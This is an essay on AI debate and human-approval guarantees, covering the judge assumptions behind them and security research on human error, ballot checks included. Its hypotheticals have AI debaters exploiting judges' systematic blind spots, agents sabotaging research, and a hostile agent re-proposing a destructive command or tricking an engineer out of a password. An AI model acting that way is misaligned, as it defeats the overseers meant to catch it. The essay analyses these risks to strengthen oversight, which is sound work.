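# Human judges in AI alignment guarantees: what security research on human error shows

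## Why some AI guarantees depend on a person, and why security faced the problem first

Some proposed methods for supervising AI systems come with a mathematical proof that they work, and several of these methods rely on a person to carry out one of the steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a compact example. One AI system, A, claims that a long piece of work comes out a certain way and writes down every step. A second system, B, looks for a mistake and points to a single step. A verifier checks only that step and the few earlier ones it draws on. The paper proves that this protocol rejects every false claim as long as B plays honestly. If the claim is false, at least one of the written steps must be wrong, so B can find it by redoing the work, and the verifier then checks that step and rejects the claim.

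The paper's motivating case is a contract or law that a language model has drafted, where "correct" means correct in a human reader's judgement. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions. When the disputed step is a matter of judgement, the verifier has to ask a human rater, so one step of the proof is "the judge checks this line". The mathematics does not show that the judge will read the line, understand it, or resist a persuasive wrong answer.

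The judge is the person whose decision the proof relies on, or a model trained to imitate such people. Computer security has relied on people in similar roles for decades. Its protocols require someone to heed a warning, compare two codes or confirm a payment, and can fail when that person doesn't.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method that most of these proofs build on. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. One side's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting.

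The simplest recursive form splits a claim into smaller claims until one remains that the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. These two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about twenty rounds one number is left, and Alice's claim about whether it is prime is false. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and test that one number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no way to win.

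Debate is meant for disputes that end on questions less clear-cut than whether a number is prime, which a computer can test. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that submits a large code change and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the coder responds by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a library call, saying the library doesn't behave that way. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live software uses a different version of the library. A person can then look up the version and decide who won without understanding the rest of the change.

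Newer protocols change the rules but still end with a person's judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either objects that the split is too fragile or chooses a sub-claim to pursue. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

Much of debate's appeal is that it requires very little human effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of N logic gates can compute the answer, a verifier needs to read only about log₂(N) + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits, thirty to learn which gate Bob disputes and three to check it. The drawback is that if a whole debate depends on one answer to one question, there is no second answer to outvote a wrong one.

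### Scalable oversight and human-verified outputs

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. In *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a simple example in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight tries to turn that hard question into easier ones that people can judge reliably. An AI assistant might help the rater, or two strong models might debate the answer.

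Li and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an AI agent carries out an entire social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and write up whichever looks most surprising, since no one told it not to. A reader who sees only the finished paper is unlikely to notice, and no automatic test covers every shortcut of this kind, so people have to stay involved at some stage.

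A second family, human-verified outputs, relies on people more directly. These are answers, actions or specifications that take effect only after a person approves them. For instance, an agent that maintains a company's database might propose deleting old records and wait for an engineer to click "approve".

Guarantees based on formal specifications depend on a person in a less obvious way. Software can prove that a program meets its specification, but someone has to confirm that the specification requires the right thing. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The proof would succeed, and the only remaining safeguard would be the person who approved the specification.

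A judge's mistake does different damage in the two families. Debate mainly uses human judgements as the reward in training, so a mistake rewards the system for a wrong answer. Approval is the last check before an action is taken, so a mistake lets through one bad action, which may be enough to cause serious harm.

### Soundness, completeness and the human oracle

A guarantee is an argument, often a proof, that a system has a stated safety property if certain listed assumptions hold. Guarantees for debate usually cover two properties, soundness and completeness, whose names come from the theory of interactive proofs. Soundness means that the protocol rejects a false claim whatever a dishonest party does. Completeness means that it accepts a true claim that someone argues honestly, whatever the opponent does. Both are needed because a protocol that rejected every claim would be sound but useless.

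When chance plays a part, the definitions require the protocol to accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false one with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. In one theorem of the 2023 paper, *c* is 3/5 and *s* is 2/5. Running the protocol many times and taking the majority outcome can bring the probability of accepting a true claim as close to 1, and a false one as close to 0, as needed.

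To prove such guarantees, theorists need a mathematical object to represent the judge. They use a human oracle, a function that returns an answer to each question put to it. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgement as such an oracle, a black box that the protocol can query but not look inside.

The guarantee from the short proof at the start can fail if the judge makes mistakes. When Alice makes a false claim and Bob points to the bad step, the judge may think the step looks fine, and then Alice wins. The proof is still valid, because it only covers a judge who answers as the oracle does. Completeness can fail in the same way. If Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob can look for a correct step that people tend to find implausible and point to that.

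Checking the mathematics more carefully cannot show whether the premise about people is true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras formalised one of their theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, but this can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the premises. They acknowledge that human judgement "is fallible in many ways", and they leave as an open problem what happens when the oracle gives wrong answers to some of the questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, likewise list good human input among their argument's assumptions.

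### Putting the people inside the protocol

Security engineers generally prefer not to depend on people. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor advises designers to keep humans out of security-critical tasks wherever they can, and quotes a textbook that calls humans "large, expensive to maintain, difficult to manage". But some tasks need knowledge of context that nobody has managed to put into a program, and some policies have too many special cases to encode, so people remain involved. Cranor counts them among the threats to the system even when they aren't malicious, because they may not understand what to do, may not care to do it, or may not be capable of doing it well.

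The security researcher Carl Ellison therefore proposed including people in the analysis of network protocols. A protocol specifies the messages that computers exchange. What people do, such as reading a screen, talking to each other or handing over a key card, traditionally counts as "out-of-band" and is left out of the analysis. Ellison calls the protocol together with the people who carry out some of its steps a "ceremony". In a ceremony, people are nodes alongside the computers, and speech, screens and physical objects are communication links. As he writes in his abstract, which Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007) reproduces, "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony". Designers can then apply variants of the methods they already use on the other steps to the human ones.

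An encrypted phone call shows the difference. Ana and Ben want to talk over the internet without anyone listening, so their phones perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each phone sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own secret, and both arrive at the same key. Someone who only listens to the exchange cannot work out the key. But Hoeher, Jung and colleagues note that the method is inherently vulnerable to an attacker who intercepts and alters the traffic. Eve can run one exchange with Ana's phone and another with Ben's. Each phone then shares a key with Eve, who can decrypt everything, listen, encrypt it again and pass it on without either phone detecting it.

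*ZRTP* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011) defines a protocol that adds a step to catch Eve. Each phone derives a short code from the public values of its exchange and displays it, and Ana and Ben read the codes aloud to each other. If Eve is in the middle, the two phones have taken part in different exchanges and the codes will almost certainly differ. The protocol forces Eve to commit to her values before she knows what the code will be, so she gets only one try. If the code has four hexadecimal digits, her chance of a match is 1 in 65,536.

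That figure assumes that Ana and Ben compare the codes. An analysis of the protocol states this as a condition without examining it. An analysis of the ceremony has to include each thing Ana does: she looks at the screen, reads out four digits, listens to Ben's, compares them, and hangs up if they differ. She may never look. Ben may say "yes, same here" out of politeness. They may notice the mismatch and carry on anyway because they have something to discuss. In each case, Eve hears the whole conversation even though both phones worked correctly. The thesis *Towards a multidisciplinary framework for the design and analysis* notes more generally that assumptions about users often fail in practice, and that an implementation can then miss the security goals its protocol was designed to meet.

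Debate is also a ceremony, though its theorists rarely call it one. It consists of two AI systems, software that enforces the rules, a screen that shows the disputed line, and a person reading it, who may be tired or alert. The theorems model the AI systems and the software in detail but represent the screen and the person together as a single function.

### Random and systematic error

A guarantee that depends on human judges can withstand their random errors far more easily than their systematic ones. Random errors vary between attempts or between people, so repetition reduces them. Systematic errors persist through repetition because people reliably make them on the same question. UK AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic errors.

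Two pools of judges answer the same hundred questions. In the first pool, each judge has an independent 10% chance of getting any question wrong. In the second, every judge gets the same ten questions wrong and the other ninety right. Judges in both pools are expected to average 90% accuracy, so a test that reports only average accuracy can't distinguish the pools. But a majority vote of five judges would correct most errors in the first pool and none in the second, and an opponent who knows the ten questions could choose one that every judge in the second pool gets wrong.

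| Chance of a wrong answer | One judge, random question | Majority of five, random question | Majority of five, opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 10% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Systematic error | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Voting can even make errors more likely. If 70% of people get a particular question wrong, a majority of five will get it wrong about 84% of the time.

The theory allows for some random error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK institute, defines the human oracle as H: X → ΔY, a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. One of the 2023 protocols works with an oracle like this. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews the literature on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. It must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists,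 say three in four. If the other system objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and the first system wins if close to three quarters of them agree. This method works well when raters differ. But if most raters share a misconception about what counts as a flaw, the poll will reflect the misconception, which will then count as the right answer under the theorem.

An adversary can exploit systematic errors, the second kind, more reliably than random ones, and so has good reason to look for them. If Ana and Ben only ever compare the first two of the four digits, for example, Eve's chance of going unnoticed rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 256.

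Debaters are better placed than Eve, because their own moves determine which question the judge answers. The institute's post warns that they could steer towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong, even if people are rarely wrong on ordinary ones. Debaters may also know which questions those are, since a system that can predict a judge's answers can predict the judge's mistakes. The 2023 model gives both debaters access to the human oracle, on the grounds that a large language model has already learned a lot about how people judge things.

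None of this requires a system that intends to deceive. Training against human reviewers produces a similar result, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), because optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. Training makes a mistake rarer when reviewers spot it and mark it down, but it does not penalise the mistakes they consistently miss.

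## Stating what the guarantee assumes about the judge

The part of a guarantee that concerns people is often one short sentence. In the debate-based safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, this sentence requires human inputs, or simulated ones, to reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". Anyone writing or assessing such a guarantee needs to know what that sentence commits them to, and the rest of the sketch explains much of this.

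A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company that uses a language-model agent, slightly better than people at the work, to do AI research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent is safe if developers train it by debate and can defend four claims:

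1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play, so that neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. When both debaters play that well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

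The claim that good play in debate leads to correct answers depends on the judge. Since developers can't check most of the agent's answers directly, the sketch uses an imaginary computation, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge evaluating every end point. M would take too much computation to run. The developers must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

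Mathematical proofs about debate help only with showing that debate matches M. Whether M's answers are true depends partly on the judge.

### From the truth to the reward

The judge in M is a model that imitates people. Buhl and colleagues therefore need to claim both that the human judgements have bounded systematic error relative to reality and that the model has bounded systematic error relative to the human judgements. If people are reliably wrong on 2% of the relevant questions and the model reliably departs from them on 3%, the reward favours the wrong answer on at most 5%. Both figures have to hold for the questions that trained debaters raise, and a model that imitates people well on ordinary questions may imitate them badly on those.

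The claims mention only systematic error because, according to the sketch, random errors should average out over the course of training. Suppose a debater scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and judges pick the wrong side at random 10% of the time. An honest debater then averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 against a dishonest one, so the noise slows learning but training still favors honesty. But if 70% of judges share a misconception about a question, the honest debater averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and further training makes the agent more likely to give the wrong answer.

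Inattention can add noise or bias. A judge who hasn't read the debate adds noise by flipping a coin, but adds a bias by always picking the longer argument, and the debaters will learn to exploit that bias. Buhl and colleagues list biases, appeals to emotion and faulty reasoning as their concerns, but the assumption must also cover judges who don't read the debate. The argument that random errors average out also requires many judgements, so it gives no protection where one person approves one action.

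The proposed evidence for the human half of the claim is empirical, such as trial debates. The sketch acknowledges that this evidence would leave gaps. In mathematics, developers can compare judgements with known answers, but the results may not carry over to fields without an answer key. In those fields, they can check only whether judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases, which would not reveal biases that nobody has identified. Nobody knows how much systematic error is low enough, and until someone sets that limit, calling the error "bounded" has no practical meaning.

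For the simulated half, the main worry is that the judge model will deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest using tests of deception and goal-directed reasoning to show that the judge model can't do this. They leave open whether this argument could work for a sufficiently capable judge, and hope that the sketch's other measures against scheming would cover the judge too. The argument is difficult to make because the model must be good enough to predict how people would assess advanced research, but too weak to deceive the people who test it.

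They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. They already make it easier by excluding questions that involve value judgements, where they expect more moral and emotional bias. They also suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong. Even so, they conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

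### The low-stakes condition

The sketch can tolerate some wrong answers because it covers only low-stakes settings, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. In the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's formal version, ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause, and k is the delay before the system's next round of retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, grows no faster than ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

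With an imperfect signal, Buhl and colleagues add a second term and the bound becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The new term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average loss never falls below about ρε′. If one bad decision costs at most £100 and ε′ is 1%, a million decisions could cost on the order of £1 million, however often the developers retrain. Retraining corrects drift in the agent, but it uses the same judges, so it doesn't correct their blind spots.

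To argue that the datacentre is low-stakes, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent makes its remaining errors where the judges can't catch them, and that each error does as much harm as possible. The argument then depends on how many errors the agent makes and how many it needs for sabotage. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run with a 1% error rate, about 20 will be bad. If effective sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, the agent is unlikely to manage it in that run, and resetting the datacentre is meant to stop it from continuing in the next. The argument fails if a single bad action, such as falsifying one table, is enough for effective sabotage.

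As an extra check on the final paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. This helps with flaws that some debates catch and others miss, but a paper with a flaw that judges reliably overlook will pass every time. Buhl and colleagues say that a saboteur would need a false paper that the reward signal very robustly fails to catch. A systematic error in the judges would make such a paper possible, so the low-stakes claim also depends on the judges.

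They doubt that the condition will hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For high-stakes settings they hope, among other things, that people make fewer errors when an error would be severe, but they present this as plausible without giving evidence. Even if it is true on average, an adversary would look for the exceptions.

### The same exercise for human approval

In a guarantee that relies on human oversight, the assumption about people can be harder to find. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro concludes that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. DeepMind argues that causing such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is a model's working knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind then reports tests in which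 the model falls short.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) traces the stealth requirement to a premise about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reasoning is that if ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under the same supervision would need the same skill. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient.

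They broke the premise into three parts, each of which could be false:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
- Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees.
- AI agents resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight.

Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents against the historical claim. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Because these were accidents, they don't directly show how oversight performs against a saboteur. But if controls miss a mistake that nobody tried to hide, there is little reason to expect them to stop disguised sabotage.

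The comparison with employees also has problems. Companies have a financial incentive to relax oversight of AI agents, and reviewers tend to scrutinise a system less as they come to trust it. Agents work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone has time to read. Many copies with the same weights may also fail in the same way at once. DeepMind itself listed several of these objections but did not resolve them.

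Barrett and colleagues also cite DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. They caution that this is weak evidence about stealth, since it may also reflect persuasion or time pressure on the users. But persuasion and time pressure are directly relevant to a guarantee that relies on human approval.

The reviewers' most practical complaint is that they can't assess the oversight because the case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, what those people can block, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the system down. They also warn of a circular dependence if the AI helps to write the monitoring and logging software that its overseers rely on.

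The review had limits. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, with little contact with DeepMind, and they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to make a deployment decision. They showed that the premise lacks support, not that it is false. A company could test the premise if it were written out in full, as something like "Named reviewers, working at the speed and volume of this agent's output, will notice and block a harmful action unless the agent has top human-level stealth."

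### Six assumptions in one

"The judge is reliable" combines several assumptions that can fail separately. Cranor offers a way to separate them. Designers first list every security-critical task that the system relies on a person to do. They then automate what they can, identify how people might fail at the remaining tasks, and look for ways to prevent those failures. If the failure rate is still too high, they reconsider automation, including imperfect tools they had rejected.

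Cranor's checklist for helping to identify failures follows a message from the screen, through the person's mind, to an action. She adapted it from research on warnings and added two components that matter here. "Capabilities" covers cases in which designers ask people to do something they cannot do. "Interference" covers attackers and faults that alter or block the message. The table below matches six assumptions about a judge to her components.

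| Assumption: the judge… | Component of the framework | Example of failure in a debate | Example of failure in an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks | Communication delivery: noticing the message and attending to it for long enough | The judge reads only the last turn | The engineer approves from a phone notification without opening the request |
| understands | Communication processing and application | The judge takes a technical term in its everyday sense | The engineer doesn't realise that the command also deletes the backups |
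| is able | Capabilities, and personal variables such as knowledge and experience | The disputed step needs mathematics that the judge never learned | The engineer has two minutes to review 4,000 lines of code |
| is not manipulated | Attitudes and beliefs, and predictable behaviour (a partial match) | A confident tone wins the judge over | The agent calls the deletion routine and urgent |
| sees a true display | Interference | The screen omits an earlier step on which the disputed line depends | The screen shows the agent's summary in place of the command |
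| reports what was found | Behaviour and motivation | The judge spots the error but clicks the wrong name | The engineer has doubts but approves to avoid a delay |

Manipulation fits Cranor's framework least well, because she designed it for people who mean no harm. She says conventional threat modelling may be better at finding the weaknesses attackers would exploit. She does ask whether people behave in predictable patterns that an attacker could use, and a dishonest debater might use such patterns against a judge.

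The framework also helps designers notice failures they might otherwise miss. When Cranor applied it to browser warnings about fraudulent websites, she cited a study in which one user thought the risk couldn't be serious because the warning included an option to continue. An "approve" button could mislead an engineer in the same way, by suggesting that someone has already ruled out the dangerous requests.

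A judgement is reliable only if all six assumptions hold at once. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, because a tired judge is more likely both to skim and to misunderstand, but the example shows that six fairly safe assumptions can be unsafe in combination. Different failures also need different remedies. Training may help a judge understand a command, but it won't help if the screen shows the wrong one.

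Cranor also uses the psychologist James Reason's distinction between mistakes, lapses and slips. People make a mistake when they carry out a plan that won't achieve their goal, such as trusting any claim that comes with a citation. In a lapse they forget a step, and in a slip they carry out a step incorrectly, such as by pressing the wrong button. Mistakes are the most likely of the three to be systematic, because people with the same wrong idea will form the same wrong plan.

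### Four kinds of fallible human

A checklist shows how people might fail, but not which failures would break a particular protocol. Formal models can. Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling human errors in security protocols*, define a human error as any departure from the steps that the protocol gives the person, whatever the reason for it. They then distinguish four kinds of human:

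- An infallible human follows every step. Protocol analysis usually takes this for granted.
- A skilled human knows the steps but can make certain specified errors, such as skipping a check.
- A rule-based human doesn't know the steps but always obeys a few simple rules.
- An untrained human may do anything, including whatever an attacker suggests.

The two middle kinds are the skilled human, which analysts model by adding possible errors to an infallible human, and the rule-based human, which they model by adding rules to an untrained one. Basin and colleagues define skilled humans but don't test them in their case studies.

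They analyse protocols with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks and can prove that none exists, however many times people run the protocol. In their model, an untrained human can send anything she knows to anyone at any time, and can accept any message. A rule excludes every sequence of events in which she breaks it. They use four rules:

- Never reveal a certain kind of information.
- Reveal it only to a named recipient, over a confidential channel.
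- Never accept a certain kind of information from anyone.
- Compare what you receive with what you already know.

Their case studies concern logging in with the help of a phone. A person wants to log in to a server, such as her bank's, through a computer that an attacker controls. She also has a phone that the attacker does not control. In a protocol called MP-Auth, she types her password into the phone, which encrypts it for the server. The login is secure if she is infallible. If she is untrained, she may type the password into the computer, and the attacker can then log in as her. If she follows a single rule, to enter the password only on the phone, the login is secure again.

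Confirming a transaction is harder. In MP-Auth's version, the phone displays the transaction the server received, and the person is meant to press "OK" if it is hers. An untrained person presses "OK" without reading, which lets the attacker's transaction through. Basin and colleagues show that no combination of their four rules prevents this, because the comparison rule applies only to messages she reads, and nothing forces her to read this one.

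In the revised protocol, the phone displays a fresh code next to the transaction, and the person has to type the code to confirm. She can no longer confirm without looking at the screen. An untrained person can still copy the code and ignore the transaction. Someone who follows the comparison rule is safe, but only because the new design makes her read the message.

Basin and colleagues compared six phone-based protocols, most of which they extended to confirm transactions as well as logins. Three of them (Cronto, Google 2-Step and one-time passwords sent by text message) guaranteed to the server that even an untrained person had taken part in the login, because she had to copy a fresh code from her phone. None of the three could guarantee that a transaction was her own, because an untrained person would copy the code for an attacker's transaction just as readily.

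Only Phoolproof protected an untrained person's transactions. She enters the transaction on the phone, which signs it, so she has nothing to check afterwards. Sound-Proof, which compares background noise recorded by the phone and the computer, couldn't confirm transactions through a compromised computer even if the person made no mistakes. An earlier comparison had rated Cronto and Phoolproof equally in every security category. The difference in how well they protect transactions appears only when the model allows for human error.

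These results show whether an attack is possible, but not how often people would make the error it requires. They assume that rule-based humans never apply a rule incorrectly, and that the transaction a person has noted down is the one she wants.

### Generating and combining errors

An analyst who lists the errors by hand may leave some out. Sempreboni and Viganò, in *X-Men*, describe a tool that generates errors automatically. It starts from the steps a person should take and produces altered versions, which they call mutations, where the person skips an action, adds one or replaces one message with another. The tool then passes each version to Tamarin, which looks for attacks.

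The effect of an error also depends on how the rest of the system responds. If someone skips a step and the software stops, no harm follows. But developers often make software more forgiving than its specification because they have noticed that users make mistakes. The tool therefore also generates matching mutations, in which the other parties accept the altered behaviour and carry on. An attack found this way may be a false alarm, because the real software might not continue. Sempreboni and Viganò suggest using the attacks as test cases for the real system.

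Sempreboni and Viganò's running example is the London Underground, where passengers touch a card on a reader at the start and end of each journey. A passenger may forget to touch in, or touch in with a travel card and out with a bank card. In the second case, the system records two incomplete journeys and may charge the maximum fare for each. No attacker is involved, and every machine works as designed. They report that, in this system and in a login service for Google Apps, the tool automatically found problems that people had previously discovered only by observing the systems or modelling the variants by hand.

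In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) add a fourth mutation, in which the person performs actions in the wrong order. They apply the method to an AI-driven reception kiosk for an office building in Rome. A visitor scans a booking code, clicks an emailed link and receives a code that opens the turnstiles. Among other goals, they check that nobody can get the turnstile code without using the emailed link.

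People can also make more than one kind of error, and can help each other make them. Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann (2022), in *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies*, define four models of how users might threaten a system, and let users pass information or objects to one another. They study machines that refund the deposit on returned containers. Some security properties failed when the analysis allowed all four threats together. This raises the question of which combinations the system can withstand.

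They answer it by arranging the combinations in a lattice, an ordering from weaker to stronger threats, and checking the properties at each point. Four threats can combine in sixteen ways, counting none and all four. A property that holds under one combination also holds under every smaller combination within it. The two deployed systems they examined each failed some relevant properties or supported them differently from the other, while their own variant met them all.

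A guarantee for an AI system could state its assumption in the same form. The guarantee might hold if reviewers either skip the explanation or copy a colleague's decision, but fail if they do both. Two reviewers would then appear to provide two checks, though only one had read anything, and only part of it. *What Are the Threats?* (Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues, 2019) gives a systematic method for listing every threat model of this kind for a given protocol and its users, so that anyone who leaves one out does so deliberately.

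### An approval protocol with four kinds of engineer

Take again the AI agent that maintains a company's database, and call the engineer who approves its commands Mira. The protocol has five steps:

1. Mira writes down a task, "delete customer records last used before 2015", and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent proposes a command to the gate, a separate program that the agent cannot alter.
3. Mira logs in to the gate with her password, and the gate displays the exact command.
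4. Mira compares the command with her note. She presses "approve" if they match and "reject" if they don't.
5. The gate runs the command only after an approval from Mira's account.

The agent may be hostile. It can propose any command and send Mira any message. The company wants three properties. Authorship means every approval from Mira's account comes from Mira herself. Soundness means the gate runs only commands that match her note. Completeness means the gate eventually runs any matching command the agent proposes.

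If Mira is infallible, all three properties hold, because the gate waits for her approval and she approves a command if and only if it matches.

Suppose instead that Mira is skilled but may sometimes press "approve" without looking at the screen. Authorship still holds, and so does completeness, because she still approves the correct commands. But soundness fails, because the agent can propose deleting every record and repeat the proposal after each rejection until she approves it without looking.

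As a rule-based human, Mira follows two rules. She types her password only into the gate, and she compares any command she reads there with her note and ignores the command if the two differ. The password rule preserves authorship. Soundness fails for the same reason as in MP-Auth. She can press "approve" without reading anything, and then the comparison rule never applies. Completeness also fails because neither rule requires her to respond.

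If Mira is untrained, all three fail. The agent can tell her it needs her password to finish the job, then use it to approve its own commands. She may also approve a harmful command herself, or leave a correct one waiting.

We can replace the button with a code, as Basin and colleagues did. The gate displays a fresh random code beside each command and runs the command only if Mira types that code. The skilled Mira now has to look before approving, and once she looks, she makes the comparison. The rule-based Mira has to read the screen to learn the code, so the comparison rule applies and she ignores any command that doesn't match. Soundness now holds for both. It still fails for the untrained Mira, who copies the code without comparing anything.

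| Mira is… | Authorship | Soundness with a button | Soundness with a code | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Skilled, but may approve without looking | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Rule-based, with the two rules above | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Untrained | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The result for the skilled Mira depends on which error she can make. If she might read the code but forget to compare the command, soundness would fail even with the code. A claim that a protocol is safe with skilled reviewers therefore means little unless it specifies which errors they can make.

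The company can now write down what soundness with the code assumes: "Mira types her password only into the gate and compares every command she reads there with the task she set." It can test each half separately. It also still assumes that the gate displays the real command, that her note describes what she wants, and that she can tell whether the command matches the note.

That last condition is easy to meet for a command with a date in it, but much harder for a literature review or a large code change. Mira needs the agent for those because she doesn't have the right answer, so she has no note of it to compare the output with. Debate is meant to get around this by narrowing the dispute to a question she can settle, but if that question is a matter of judgement, she can read everything, follow every rule and still choose the wrong side. In the terms of Basin and colleagues, she is then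 a skilled human whose permitted error is to give the wrong answer. The assumption has to specify which questions a careful judge would get wrong in this way, and how easily an opponent could find one.

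## Estimating how often people check at all

An assumption such as "Mira compares every command with the task she set" is about behaviour, and researchers have measured very similar behaviour in elections. In many US polling places, voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, and a ballot-marking device prints their choices on paper, which becomes the official vote. If malware makes the device print a different name, officials who later audit the paper will confirm the wrong result, so only the voter can catch the change. Like Mira, the voter knows what she asked for and has to compare it with what the machine produced.

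### Looking and finding

A voter has to look at the printout before she can find a mistake in it. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured the two steps separately. They gave 108 people in Houston a list of candidates to vote for, then secretly changed at least one choice on each person's printout. Only 25 people looked at the printout, and 19 of those found a change. In general,

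P(catches the fault) = P(looks) × P(finds it, given that she looks),

which here gives 23.1% × 76% = 17.6%. The formula doesn't assume that the two steps are independent, but both factors must describe the same people under the same conditions.

Getting everyone to look would have raised the overall rate more than perfecting detection among those who looked. If all 25 people who looked had found a change, the rate would have risen only to 23.1%, whereas it would have reached 76% if all 108 had looked and done as well as those 25 actually did.

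Reminders had a large effect on whether participants looked at their printed ballots. Of those who saw written reminders on the screen and heard spoken ones before voting and after printing, 44% looked, compared with 2% of those who got no reminder. Ballot length also mattered, with 33% looking at a ballot with five contests and 14% at one with forty. Kortum and colleagues concluded that voters can detect errors but mostly don't try, so officials should concentrate on getting them to look.

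### A changed contest on every ballot

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports a less encouraging second factor. The researchers set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines modified to get one contest wrong on every printout. The 241 participants, who thought they were trying out a new type of machine, voted in 13 contests from a recent local ballot. An observer noted who examined the printout for at least two seconds, and the researchers counted how many participants told a poll worker about the error.

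Without prompting, 40% looked and 6.6% reported the error. In an exit survey, 7.8% correctly named the altered contest. The researchers also tried a sign, three spoken prompts, and a slate (a written list of candidates to vote for). The last column below is the number who reported the error divided by the number who looked.

| What the voter received | People | Looked | Reported the error | Reports per person who looked |
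|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 91 | 40% | 6.6% | 17% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% | 50% (2 of 4) |
| A reminder at check-in to review the ballot | 30 | 47% | 7% | 14% |
| After printing: "the paper ballot is the official record" | 25 | 92% | 16% | 17% |
| After printing: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection?" | 31 | 39% | 13% | 33% |
| A slate, and the "official record" prompt | 13 | 100% | 38% | 38% |
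| A slate, and the "carefully reviewed" prompt | 21 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The sign and the check-in reminder did not significantly affect whether voters looked at their printed ballots or reported errors. Eleven of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed it. Prompts worked better when they came after the ballot printed, while the voter could still act on them.

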